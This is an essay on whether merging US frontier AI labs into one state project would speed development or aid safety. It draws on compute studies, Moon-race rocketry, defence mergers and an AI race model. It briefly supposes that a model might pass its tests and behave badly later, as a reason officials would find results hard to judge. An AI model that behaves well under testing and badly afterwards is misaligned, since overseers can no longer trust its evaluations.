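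The most direct attempt to measure the role of compute, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), produced opposite answers depending on how compute was measured. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers' work, which is above 1 when one can readily replace the other and close to 0 when neither is much use alone. With raw compute, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean that good researchers can make up for scarce chips. When they instead counted the experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model, the estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. Neither result is firm, because they had only 27 data points and assumed that every lab divided its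 compute between research and training in the same proportion.

In the large-experiment model, the number of near-full-size experiments a lab can run depends on its research compute divided by the compute in its main training runs. If a merged lab used its extra chips to train a model four times as big, it could run no more of these experiments than before. To speed up its research, it would have to build smaller models than its chips allowed, which a government racing China might not want to do.

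Evidence from inside Anthropic in late 2026 suggests that chips for research matter more than chips for giant training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. He still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

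METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would also buy them more chips for experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula, he attributed less than half of the acceleration to AI and much of it to research compute. If he is right,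 pooling chips would speed development a good deal.

Larsen and Dean (2026), who want to slow AI down, have estimated the effect of cutting labs' research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they propose that labs spend no more than 15% of their compute on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The lab in their worked example starts at 64%, so the cap would remove about three-quarters of its research compute, roughly the reverse of merging four labs. The one-year delay is not far from the fifteen months above, although both figures rest on guesses.

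Pooling chips should become more valuable as AI does more of the research. AI researchers run on chips, so a lab with four times the chips could run four times as many AI researchers. If AI did all the work, the two exponents in Greenblatt's formula would add up to 1, and a merger that quadrupled a lab's chips would quadruple its pace of research. That is an upper limit, because researchers working in parallel repeat some of one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter. When it is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

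### Less duplication, and help from the state

Four labs that keep their methods secret have to discover many things four times, whereas a merged lab could share each discovery at once. The faster ideas already spread between labs, the less a merger would save. OpenAI previewed its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through problems step by step, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a comparable model, along with much of the method, four months later. Departing staff also take ideas with them. In a merged lab, thousands of researchers would still duplicate some of each other's work.

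Pooling might also reveal methods that smaller labs miss, but a merger of four labs would probably uncover few of them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in big ones. In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. That is a 100,000-fold difference in scale, while merging four labs would increase scale at most fourfold.

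The state can also supply things that companies struggle to get, such as land, building permits and grid connections, without merging the labs. In 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for private AI data centres.

Security is a stronger reason to have a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. Preventing theft would not make American researchers faster, but it would stop China from getting their results without doing the research. But a single project would be a more valuable target for foreign spies. Forethought adds that China might merge its own labs in response, or blockade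 Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Forethought could not tell whether the United States would end up further ahead.

### Four chances instead of one

Progress also depends on finding the right idea, and a merger leaves fewer people to choose which ideas to try. If four labs each try a different approach to a problem, and each approach has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. A merged lab that backed only one approach would have a better chance of success only if that approach were more than 76% likely to work.

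The economist Richard Nelson set out the reasoning behind such bets in his 1961 paper *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts*. Early in a project, estimates of which design will be best are unreliable, but early work is cheap compared with full development. It can therefore be worth starting several designs, learning from them and then dropping all but the best. Nelson argued that this makes most sense when the advance is large, early tests reveal a lot and each extra attempt costs little. AI research is uncertain enough for this approach and small experiments are cheap enough, but a full-size training run may be too expensive.

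The 76% is too high if the labs' bets resemble one another, and they probably do. The labs hire one another's staff, read the same papers and mostly build on the same design, the transformer. Suppose that with probability c all four labs are in effect making the same bet, and that otherwise their bets are independent. The chance of at least one success is then 30% × c + 76% × (1 − c). If c is 0.5, this comes to 53%. If c is 1, it is 30%, the same as with a single lab.

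A merged lab that worked faster could also try more ideas in the same time. If merging doubles its pace, it can try a second approach when the first fails, which raises its chance of success to 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The separate labs still do better unless c is above 0.54. The table repeats this calculation for other values of k, assuming that the number of attempts grows in proportion to the pace.

| Power of compute (k) | Merged lab's pace, compared with one old lab | Merged lab's chance of success | Merging wins if c is above |
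|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 42% | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 1.9 times | 49% | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 51% | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 61% | 0.33 |

These figures favor the merged lab because they assume its managers would promptly admit failure, which Soviet officials found hard, and then pick a truly different approach. The lab could instead divide its staff into four teams, each with its own approach, much as the Mikoyan bureau tested two kinds of wing for the MiG-21. But its managers would have to keep funding approaches they did not believe in, whereas today a researcher with an unpopular idea can take it to a rival lab.

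A merger could also reduce how much the staff get done. Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic, and jhallard's imagined state-controlled lab loses senior researchers. Security clearances would add to the losses, because they generally require American citizenship and many of the labs' researchers come from abroad. On Greenblatt's formula, the research speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3 if the merged lab's staff did half as much as one lab's staff had done before. If they did less than a third as much, the merged lab would be slower than any of the four had been. That would be a very large drop for an organization that could recruit from four labs, so on these numbers departures alone probably would not cancel the gain from pooled chips.

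### The N-1: a Moon rocket with too many enemies

The race to the Moon shows how pooling and rivalry affected development. Both superpowers paid for it with public money, and the United States, whose programme was more centralized, won. The Soviet Moon rocket was the giant N-1, whose history *Fighting Each Other* (Siddiqi, 2014) reconstructs from letters, decrees and memoirs.

In June 1960 the Soviet leadership approved a rocket that could put 60 to 80 tons into orbit, and gave the job to Korolev's bureau. Korolev wanted to send people to the Moon and the planets, but the armed forces paid for most space work, so he also promised them battle stations in orbit. They were unimpressed, and that September a general in charge of missile procurement asked him what military use a 75-ton spaceship would have.

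Korolev needed very powerful engines, and his rival Glushko was the only man in the country with a record of building them. The two disagreed about fuel. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, which lifts more for each ton of propellant. But liquid oxygen boils away at −183 °C, and an early missile that used it took up to 20 hours to prepare for launch. Glushko wanted to burn a toxic fuel called UDMH with nitrogen tetroxide. Both can sit in a rocket's tanks for long periods, and they ignite on contact, so the generals preferred them for missiles that had to be ready to fire at once. Glushko was already building engines of this kind for the army. He also had a technical reason to avoid oxygen: his last big single-chamber oxygen engine had repeatedly exploded in tests.

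During Stalin's terror, Korolev and Glushko each had to denounce the other, and Korolev later worked as Glushko's deputy in a prison camp for engineers. They stayed on good terms until the mid-1950s, when Glushko began to deliver engines late or refuse to design them. In 1959 Korolev asked Leonid Brezhnev, who oversaw missiles for the Communist Party, to take Glushko off a new missile called the R-9. The ministry refused, but Korolev had found a possible replacement in Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer with no experience of rockets.

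In July 1962 Khrushchev appointed a commission under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, to review the N-1's design. Its members, who included dozens of scientists, officers and engineers, spent two weeks comparing the propellants on efficiency, cost, safety and engine design. Korolev estimated that developing the oxygen engines would cost 8.1 million rubles, against 18.9 million for Glushko's. The commission voted unanimously for Korolev, but Glushko still refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace, but this failed, and Kuznetsov got the contract.

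According to Siddiqi, an engineer could defy the head of a dictatorship because chief designers had enormous prestige after Sputnik and officials knew too little about space technology to challenge them. The army also backed Glushko because it depended on his missile engines. Two successive defence ministers opposed flying to the Moon at all.

Glushko and Chelomey then proposed a competing Moon rocket in the mid-1960s, with Glushko's engines. The government gave them money and did not drop the proposal until 1968, although more than 500 organizations were already working on the N-1. Meanwhile, Glushko wrote to officials that Kuznetsov's engines were unfit for use.

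Kuznetsov struggled to get his engines tested. Glushko's military engines occupied most of the stands at the main Soviet test site, and the equipment for Kuznetsov's arrived late. The programme's leaders also decided not to build a stand big enough to fire the entire first stage on the ground, so its 30 engines first ran together at launch.

All four N-1 launches failed. The first rocket flew for about a minute in February 1969. The second fell back and destroyed its launch pad on 3 July 1969, 17 days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. The last two broke up in June 1971 and November 1972. In 1974 the government dismissed Korolev's successor, Vasily Mishin, merged his bureau with Glushko's and put Glushko in charge. Work on the N-1 stopped. Glushko then proposed a family of giant rockets that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, the combination he had opposed for more than a decade. One of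 them, Energia, flew successfully twice in the late 1980s.

Rivalry clearly slowed the Soviet N-1 moon rocket, because it divided the money and test stands and kept the country's best engine designer, Valentin Glushko, out of its biggest rocket project. But Korolev's quarrel with Glushko left him in this position only because no one else had experience building large engines. With a second experienced engine bureau, Glushko's refusal would have been a minor problem. A merged AI lab could have the same weakness if a single group ran all its training systems and the group's leader disagreed with the plan.

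The 1974 merger let one bureau shut down the other's rocket instead of combining their strengths. Kuznetsov's engines for that rocket were good enough that an American company bought about three dozen of them in the 1990s. They powered four successful launches of the Antares rocket before one of the engines exploded in October 2014.

Differences in timing and spending also make it hard to draw a simple lesson about pooling resources from the Moon race. The Soviet government did not formally commit to a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy. Its project cost 4.5 billion rubles, compared with about $25 billion for Apollo. Official exchange rates were nearly meaningless, but the Americans almost certainly spent far more.

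### Apollo, with one manager and many contractors

Boeing made the first stage of Apollo's Saturn V rocket, North American Aviation the second stage and the main spacecraft, Douglas the third stage and Grumman the lander. Apollo employed about 400,000 people at its peak. George Mueller, who took over NASA's crewed spaceflight in 1963, brought in Samuel Phillips, an air force general who had managed the Minuteman missile. Phillips ran a central office that controlled schedules and design changes, so contractors needed approval to alter any part that affected another company's work.

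NASA had its own serious technical dispute at the same time as the Soviets. Some engineers wanted to fly a huge rocket straight to the Moon. Wernher von Braun's rocket centre preferred to assemble the ship in Earth orbit, while another group proposed sending a small lander down from lunar orbit. In June 1962 von Braun gave up his centre's plan and backed the lander as the best way to meet Kennedy's deadline. NASA announced the decision in July, the same month Keldysh's commission met. Kennedy's science adviser kept objecting for months, but von Braun built the rocket the plan required.

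The Americans also hit the problem Glushko feared. The F-1, the large oxygen engine for the Saturn V's first stage, had violent pressure waves that could destroy it within a fraction of a second. Engineers at its maker, Rocketdyne, set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the flame would settle down, and ran roughly 2,000 full-scale firings before they were satisfied. NASA also fired each first stage on the ground before flight. That testing let Mueller risk launching the complete rocket on its first flight, instead of adding one stage at a time. The Saturn V flew 13 times from 1967 and never blew up, although its second flight had serious engine trouble.

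Apollo supports the case for pooling, even allowing for the fire that killed three astronauts in 1967. One office had the authority to settle disputes and the money to test its choices. But NASA was a civilian agency with its own budget, so von Braun did not have to persuade generals that they needed the Saturn V. A merged AI lab would probably have to serve the military, the intelligence agencies and the economy at once, and Korolev's rocket suffered from that kind of mixed purpose.

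### Atlas and Titan

The air force had earlier shown that a government can pool money and management while keeping the teams separate. In the mid-1950s it urgently wanted a missile that could reach the Soviet Union. Convair was already working on one, called Atlas, and in 1955 the air force hired Martin to build another, called Titan, in case Atlas failed. It chose different companies for the two missiles' engines. General Bernard Schriever's office managed both projects, and a separate engineering firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, oversaw the technical work.

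The two teams took different technical risks. Convair's engineers doubted that a large engine would start reliably at high altitude, so they lit all of Atlas's main engines on the ground. They saved weight with steel tanks so thin that they would collapse without pressure inside. Martin's engineers gave Titan I a second stage that ignited in flight. Both designs worked, and Atlas entered service in 1959 and Titan I in 1962.

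With hindsight, the United States could have managed with just one of the two missiles, Atlas and Titan. Atlas did not fail, and Minuteman, which burned solid fuel and was easier to keep ready, began to replace both within a few years. It is also hard to show that competition sped up Atlas. But Titan was useful in other ways. Its next version, Titan II, used storable propellants much like Glushko's and carried astronauts in the Gemini programme, while NASA kept liquid oxygen for the Saturn V. The Americans did not have to choose one propellant for everything, so a dispute over propellants could not split their whole space programme.

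For AI, the equivalent would be a national supply of chips shared among several labs, each with its own research plan. This would lose part of the gain in the compute example, because no lab would have all the chips. But the labs could pursue different approaches independently, and officials could move chips towards whichever did best, as Nelson's reasoning suggests. They would need the technical judgement to do so, which Soviet officials lacked when they funded the N-1 and its rival together.

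### Known technology and uncertain frontiers

In *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues that central control works well for familiar technology and badly at uncertain frontiers. Planners can run standardized operations, he says, but lack the local knowledge to tell which new technology will succeed. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik but missed the computer revolution. In 1980 Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research went into improving processes, but Japan stalled when the frontier moved to software. Frey also thinks France's state planning and Italy's state-owned companies suited steady, predictable progress and coped badly with rapid change.

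These national histories differ in much more than central planning, so they are weak evidence about merging labs. The Soviet jet projects fit Frey's argument better, since officials took control from the designers only after Germany had shown that jet engines worked. Apollo is also close to what Frey thinks planners can handle. Although the engineering was extremely difficult and nobody had been to the Moon, NASA knew exactly what success would be, understood the physics and had inherited the F-1 engine from a project that began in the 1950s. The N-1 is harder for Frey to explain, because it used an innovative engine in a system full of competition, and it failed partly because nobody could end that competition.

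Some of Frey's evidence about AI was out of date when he published it. He noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, but OpenAI's o3 had already scored more than 75% in December 2024. Much of o3's improvement came from a new way of training models to reason, though, so the result partly supports Frey's view that exploration matters more than size. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress also supports that view.

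AI labs improve known methods and search for new ones at the same time. They know that more compute and more training on well-defined tasks will make their models better, and a merged lab could probably do that faster. Finding the next method like o3's is more like the search for a jet engine, and several labs seem less likely than one to miss it, unless their approaches already overlap heavily. Since the United States has the leading labs, it may have no foreign success to copy.

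## What fewer contractors did to US aerospace

Most American aerospace companies merged but stayed in private hands, so their history gives some idea of what happens when the number of teams falls without a move to state ownership. The government was still heavily involved, because it was their biggest customer and had encouraged the mergers.

### One buyer and its suppliers

The Pentagon is the only American customer for fighters and ballistic missiles. It writes the requirements, pays for development and tests the result, usually with one prime contractor for each large system.

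The type of contract determines who pays when a project costs more than expected. A cost-plus contract repays the company's costs and adds a fee, while a fixed-price contract pays a set sum. Suppose a radar expected to cost $100 million ends up costing $150 million. Under a cost-plus contract with an $8 million fee, the government pays $158 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the company loses $42 million.

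Fixed-price contracts push companies to save money, but they work badly for something nobody has built before. The navy used one in 1988 for the A-12, a stealth bomber for aircraft carriers. The design became too heavy and too expensive, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 1991 before it had flown. The lawsuits lasted until 2014. Cost-plus contracts suit uncertain work better, but they give the supplier little reason to economize and require the buyer to do a lot of auditing.

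Like the Soviet state, the Pentagon sometimes pays rivals to build flying prototypes. In 1974 General Dynamics' YF-16 competed against Northrop's YF-17. The air force chose the YF-16, which became the F-16, and the navy had the YF-17 developed into its F/A-18.

### The last supper

In 1993 William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, invited the industry's executives to dinner and told them to combine into fewer, larger companies. He warned that the shrinking post-Cold War budget would endanger at least half of the jet, missile and satellite makers at the dinner. The industry came to call the event the last supper. The Pentagon also let merged companies charge some of their restructuring costs to government contracts.

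The executives took the advice. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, and in 1997 Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas and Raytheon bought the defence businesses of Hughes and Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) reports that the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to 5. It also reports that between 1990 and 1998 the number of companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to 3, and the number making fixed-wing aircraft fell from 8 to 3.

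These counts are rough. The same report lists Boeing and Lockheed Martin as the country's two suppliers of expendable rockets in 2020, although they had merged their rocket businesses in 2006 and SpaceX was already launching military satellites by 2020.

It is also unclear how much the dinner mattered. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025), a paper published at Vanderbilt University, disputes the idea that the industry consolidated only because of it. Falling budgets seem to have played a large part. The Department of Defense cites a study that found $10 billion to $11 billion of defence mergers a year when military spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion a year when spending grew after the attacks of September 2001. A company that loses one big contest may wait many years for the next, and it cannot keep its designers that long. In November 1996 the Pentagon dropped McDonnell Douglas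 from the contest to build the future F-35 fighter, and a month later the company agreed to a takeover by Boeing.

### What the mergers did to contracts

The mergers changed some markets far more than others. Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, used these differences to estimate the mergers' effects. They sorted 4.3 million Pentagon contract actions (new contracts and changes to old ones) from 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles, ships and research.

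They measured concentration in each market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. A monopoly scores 1, and four equal companies score 0.25. If companies with shares *a* and *b* merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. Before their merger, Lockheed had 21.6% of spending on guided missiles and Martin Marietta had 4.9%, so the index for missiles should have risen by about 0.02. For weapons such as guns, Martin Marietta had 20.7% but Lockheed had almost nothing, so the index should barely have moved.

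If mergers affect how the Pentagon buys things, missile contracts should have changed more than gun contracts after 1995. Carril and Duggan made this kind of comparison for all four big mergers at once. As a check, they also looked at the merger that Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman announced in 1997 and abandoned the next year, after the Justice Department challenged it with the Pentagon's support. If some other trend were reducing competition wherever big contractors overlapped, competition should also have fallen in the markets this merger would have affected, but it did not.

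Carril and Duggan found that a merger between two companies with 10% of a market each would raise the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. It would also raise the share of money in cost-plus contracts by about 5 points, from an average of 15%. The result on contract types is less certain. When they invented random mergers for comparison, about 8% produced a result at least as statistically strong, compared with 4% for the result on competition.

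These effects are differences between markets. Across the Pentagon, the share of contract actions open to competition rose from 70.5% to 77.4% during the 1990s.

Carril and Duggan found no evidence that the mergers made weapons more expensive. Spending in the markets that the mergers affected most fell relative to spending in other markets. They also looked at 194 major weapons programmes, 118 of them run by companies that merged. After a merger, a programme's estimated cost was 1% to 2% higher than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

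Their preferred explanation is that the Pentagon is too powerful a customer to overcharge. About 70% of Lockheed Martin's revenue came from the US government, and a company that raised the price of one missile would risk losing the next contract. The mergers may also have cut costs, which would have offset any higher profit margins.

The study's main gap is that its data did not cover quality. Carril and Duggan give the example of a contractor that faces less competition and keeps its price the same but does less field testing. An AI project could likewise deliver a model on budget with too little testing.

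### Twelve years to deliver a weapon

The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the average time from the start of a major Pentagon weapons programme to its first usable delivery at just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that had already delivered took 11 years on average, and another 17 expected to take more than 12. The true average is probably higher, because GAO left out six programmes that had not set a new delivery date, and eight others had postponed tests or other milestones without changing the final date.

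GAO blames the Pentagon rather than the mergers, because the Pentagon fixes requirements years in advance and starts programmes before the technology is ready. Of 40 programmes on a Pentagon fast track meant to take five years, 18 started with immature technologies. The Pentagon can also be slow to cancel programmes. The air force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

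The F-22 and F-35 fighters allow a crude comparison of the industry before and after the mergers. Lockheed won the F-22 contest in April 1991, when eight American companies still made military aircraft, and the plane entered service in December 2005. Lockheed Martin won the F-35 contest in October 2001, after the mergers, and the first F-35s were ready for service in July 2015. Both took about fourteen years. This is weak evidence because most of the F-22's development also happened after the mergers, though the programme was already slow when they began.

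Other things changed as the number of contractors fell. Budgets shrank, so the Pentagon stretched programmes out and started fewer new ones, which gave designers less practice. Aircraft also became much more complicated, and a modern fighter needs millions of lines of software. The mergers probably made things somewhat worse by weakening competition for contracts, but they do not look like the main reason weapons take so long to develop.

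### From two rocket suppliers to one, and back

Space launch is a better test, because the government went from two suppliers to one and back to two within about ten years, while what it bought hardly changed.

By 2005 only Boeing, with its Delta rockets, and Lockheed Martin, with its Atlas rockets, could launch the government's heavier satellites. The Pentagon had to keep both rockets in case a failure grounded one. It had learned this after the *Challenger* accident of 1986, when the government was relying on the Space Shuttle to launch nearly everything. But there were too few launches to support two companies, so the Pentagon planned to divide the launches between them without competition and pay them nearly $550 million a year for their factories and launch pads.

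In May 2005 Boeing and Lockheed Martin proposed to merge their rocket businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance (ULA). It would keep both companies' rockets but combine their staff and factories, which the companies said would save about $150 million a year.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, was unconvinced. In a letter to the Pentagon, *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*, FTC official Moiseyev (2006) predicted higher prices and less innovation. He thought that even if the joint venture saved money, a monopoly would have little reason to pass the savings on. He also doubted that a new company such as SpaceX could enter the market soon, because developing a rocket took many years and more than $1 billion. The satellites cost about $1 billion each and took five years to build, so the government would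 trust them only to a proven company.

The Pentagon replied that a single workforce would launch more often and so become more reliable. In October 2006 the FTC gave way and approved the merger with conditions. It required ULA to treat other companies' satellites fairly, for example, but did not try to restore competition between the two rockets, because the Pentagon had decided that the national security benefits mattered more.

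The Pentagon got the reliability it wanted. By the end of 2024, ULA had launched more than 150 missions without destroying a satellite. Its worst result for a customer was a 2007 flight that left two spy satellites in too low an orbit. The merger may not deserve much of the credit, because the Atlas V had never failed before it either, but the monopoly evidently did not make ULA careless. The type of contract may have helped. GAO's *Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle* (2015) describes a cost-reimbursement contract, under which ULA would have gained little by skipping an inspection and could have lost a billion-dollar satellite.

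The government did worse on cost. GAO found in 2014 that it had bought its launches only from ULA from 2006 to 2013 but had little insight into what they cost. The Pentagon was the only big customer, but it still lacked the information it needed to bargain. Launch costs fell after 2013. Sousa (2025), in a presentation on estimating launch costs, links the fall to a buying strategy from 2011 that combined steady production, long-term commitments and chances for competition. Competition may have been only part of the reason.

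In April 2016 SpaceX won the first competitive fixed-price launch contract in more than a decade. ULA did not bid, so this contest also had only one entrant. More recent prices suggest SpaceX is cheaper. In October 2025 the Space Force agreed to pay SpaceX an average of $143 million for each of five launches and ULA $214 million for each of two, according to *Pentagon contract figures show ULA's Vulcan rocket is getting more expensive*. However, some military missions are much harder than others, so these averages are not directly comparable.

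Moiseyev was right about innovation. ULA did not fly a new rocket until Vulcan in January 2024, more than 17 years after the merger, and by then SpaceX had been landing its boosters for eight years. He was also right that SpaceX would not change the market quickly, since it took about ten years to win that first contract.

ULA was very dependable with its existing designs and slow to replace them. One might expect the same from a good state AI lab with no rivals.

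### What Falcon 9 cost

SpaceX broke ULA's monopoly with help from another part of the government, NASA. In 2006 NASA started paying companies to develop rockets and spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station after the shuttle retired. It paid fixed sums when a company reached agreed milestones, and companies had to invest their own money too. NASA paid SpaceX $396 million and SpaceX put in $454 million, according to Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*.

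NASA also had less trouble stopping payments than the Soviet army did. One of its original choices, Rocketplane Kistler, could not raise its share of the money, so NASA ended the agreement in 2007 and picked Orbital Sciences instead. Dropping Kistler was easier because the company had missed a clear target and NASA had not yet spent much on it.

SpaceX said that its Falcon 9 rocket cost about $300 million to develop, on top of about $90 million for the smaller, earlier Falcon 1. NASA verified these figures. NASA also estimated what the Falcon 9 should have cost, using a cost model based on past NASA and air force projects. The table compares estimates from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) with the total of $390 million.

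| NASA's estimate | Contract assumed | Estimated cost | Compared with $390 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, with NASA's usual methods | Cost-plus | $3,977 million | 10.2 times |
| 2010, with more commercial methods | Cost-plus | $1,695 million | 4.3 times |
| 2011, after correcting the inputs | Cost-plus | $1,383 million | 3.5 times |
| 2011, after correcting the inputs | Fixed-price | $443 million | 1.1 times |

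NASA's revised estimate is that a traditional project would have cost about three and a half times as much as SpaceX spent to build the Falcon 9. The claim that SpaceX built it for a tenth of what NASA would have spent comes from the earlier estimate in the top row. NASA revised its inputs after its staff visited SpaceX and learned that the Falcon 9 reused more of the Falcon 1 and more off-the-shelf parts than they had thought. They also learned that some of the rocket's structure had been entered in the model as electronics, which made it look more expensive.

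The close match in the bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because NASA already knew what SpaceX had spent when it made that estimate. NASA also set the model to assume no government oversight, stable requirements and an efficient team, so the result cannot be evidence that a fixed-price contract produces those conditions. About half of the gap between the two 2011 estimates exists because the fixed-price one leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for problems.

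NASA did not analyse in detail why SpaceX was so much cheaper. SpaceX credited its small workforce and making most parts itself. It estimated that each dollar it sent to a subcontractor cost $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overheads and profit. If that is right, a single organization can be efficient when it does a lot of its own work, which is a point in favour of merging. But SpaceX was also a new company competing against established ones, which a merged national lab would not be.

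Having two cargo companies helped when launches failed. Orbital's Antares rocket exploded in October 2014, and a Falcon 9 carrying cargo broke up in June 2015. SpaceX kept delivering while Antares was out of service, and in December 2015 Orbital launched its next cargo ship on a ULA Atlas rocket. Even counting the failed launches as paid flights that delivered nothing, Zapata estimated that SpaceX delivered cargo for about $89,000 a kilogram and Orbital for about $135,000, compared with about $272,000 on the shuttle.

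### Two ways to carry astronauts

In September 2014 NASA used fixed-price contracts again, this time to carry astronauts to the station. Boeing received $4.2 billion, according to EarthSky's *NASA says it failed the astronauts on Starliner* (2026), and SpaceX received $2.6 billion. Boeing had decades of experience with NASA and looked like the safer choice.

SpaceX flew its first astronauts in May 2020 and began regular flights that November. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed to reach the International Space Station on an uncrewed test in 2019 and succeeded on a second in 2022. On 5 June 2024 it took off with two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, for a mission of 8 to 14 days. As it approached the station, several thrusters failed, and the crew had trouble steering.

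Starliner stayed at the station while engineers tried to work out whether it was safe, and its flight lasted 93 days, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). NASA brought it home empty in September, and Wilmore and Williams returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. If NASA had hired only Boeing, the two astronauts would have had to fly home in a capsule that NASA did not trust or wait for a seat on a Russian one.

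In February 2026, NASA published a 311-page report on Starliner's crewed flight test. Investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and cultural breakdowns (NASA's announcement, in Ex Terra JSC, *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*). NASA put the flight in its most serious category of mishap. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling failure was not in the hardware. He also said NASA had let its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts influence its decisions (Chemical Facility Security News, *NASA Releases Starliner CFT Investigation Report*, 2026).

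Isaacman's admission complicates the case for keeping several teams. The second supplier got the astronauts home, but NASA's wish to keep two suppliers had helped put them in danger. In 2019, NASA's inspector general had already found that NASA paid Boeing more than its fixed price, partly to keep the company in the programme.

NASA might have been stricter with Boeing if it had had five companies to choose from. With only two, it could not drop one without going back to a single supplier. Similarly, if a government kept two AI labs and one had a dangerous model, officials might be slow to stop that lab's work because they would not want to depend on the other.

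### What carries over to AI labs

Frontier labs depend on the government much less than Lockheed Martin does, because they sell to millions of individuals and many thousands of companies. This gives the Pentagon less bargaining power, which helps explain how Anthropic could refuse the terms the Department of War demanded in February 2026. If Carril and Duggan are right that the Pentagon's buying power kept prices down after the defence mergers, officials should not count on that power to keep prices down at a merged AI company with many other customers.

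A state project might lose most of those customers, especially if it classified its best models. It would then look much like ULA before 2016, with one supplier and one main buyer. The government would probably have to pay whatever the project cost, because nobody can promise a fixed price for a model they don't know how to build. Officials would also find the results harder to judge than ULA's customers did, because a model can pass its tests and still behave badly later, whereas those customers could see whether a satellite had reached its orbit.

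The economic case for merging is also different for AI labs. The defence companies merged when their only large customer was cutting its spending, and some of them would probably have closed anyway. Private investors are still willing to fund several frontier labs, so a merger today would remove teams that taxpayers do not have to support. That could change if investors lost faith in the labs, as Schneier and Sanders expect.

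SpaceX also had an opening that a new AI lab might not have. NASA was willing to pay for a new rocket while the Pentagon was buying only from ULA, and SpaceX could get engineers, materials and private customers without ULA's help. A state AI project might control most of the country's advanced chips and bar its staff from working elsewhere. If it became slow or careless, it would be very hard for a newcomer to replace. The government could make replacing it easier by reserving some chips for outside labs and letting several agencies choose their own suppliers.

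## Would ending the race between labs leave more room for safety?

A state project that controlled most of the country's AI chips would be hard to replace if it became careless, but its supporters expect it to be more careful than today's labs. A company that spends six extra months testing a model may see a competitor release a similar one first, so it has a reason to test less than it thinks wise. A single project would have no American competitor. If pooled chips also put it well ahead of China, it could pause development for months when it found a problem and still finish first.

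### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) put this argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

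A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, μ, sets how much skill matters in the race. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little, but when μ is small, skimping can decide it.

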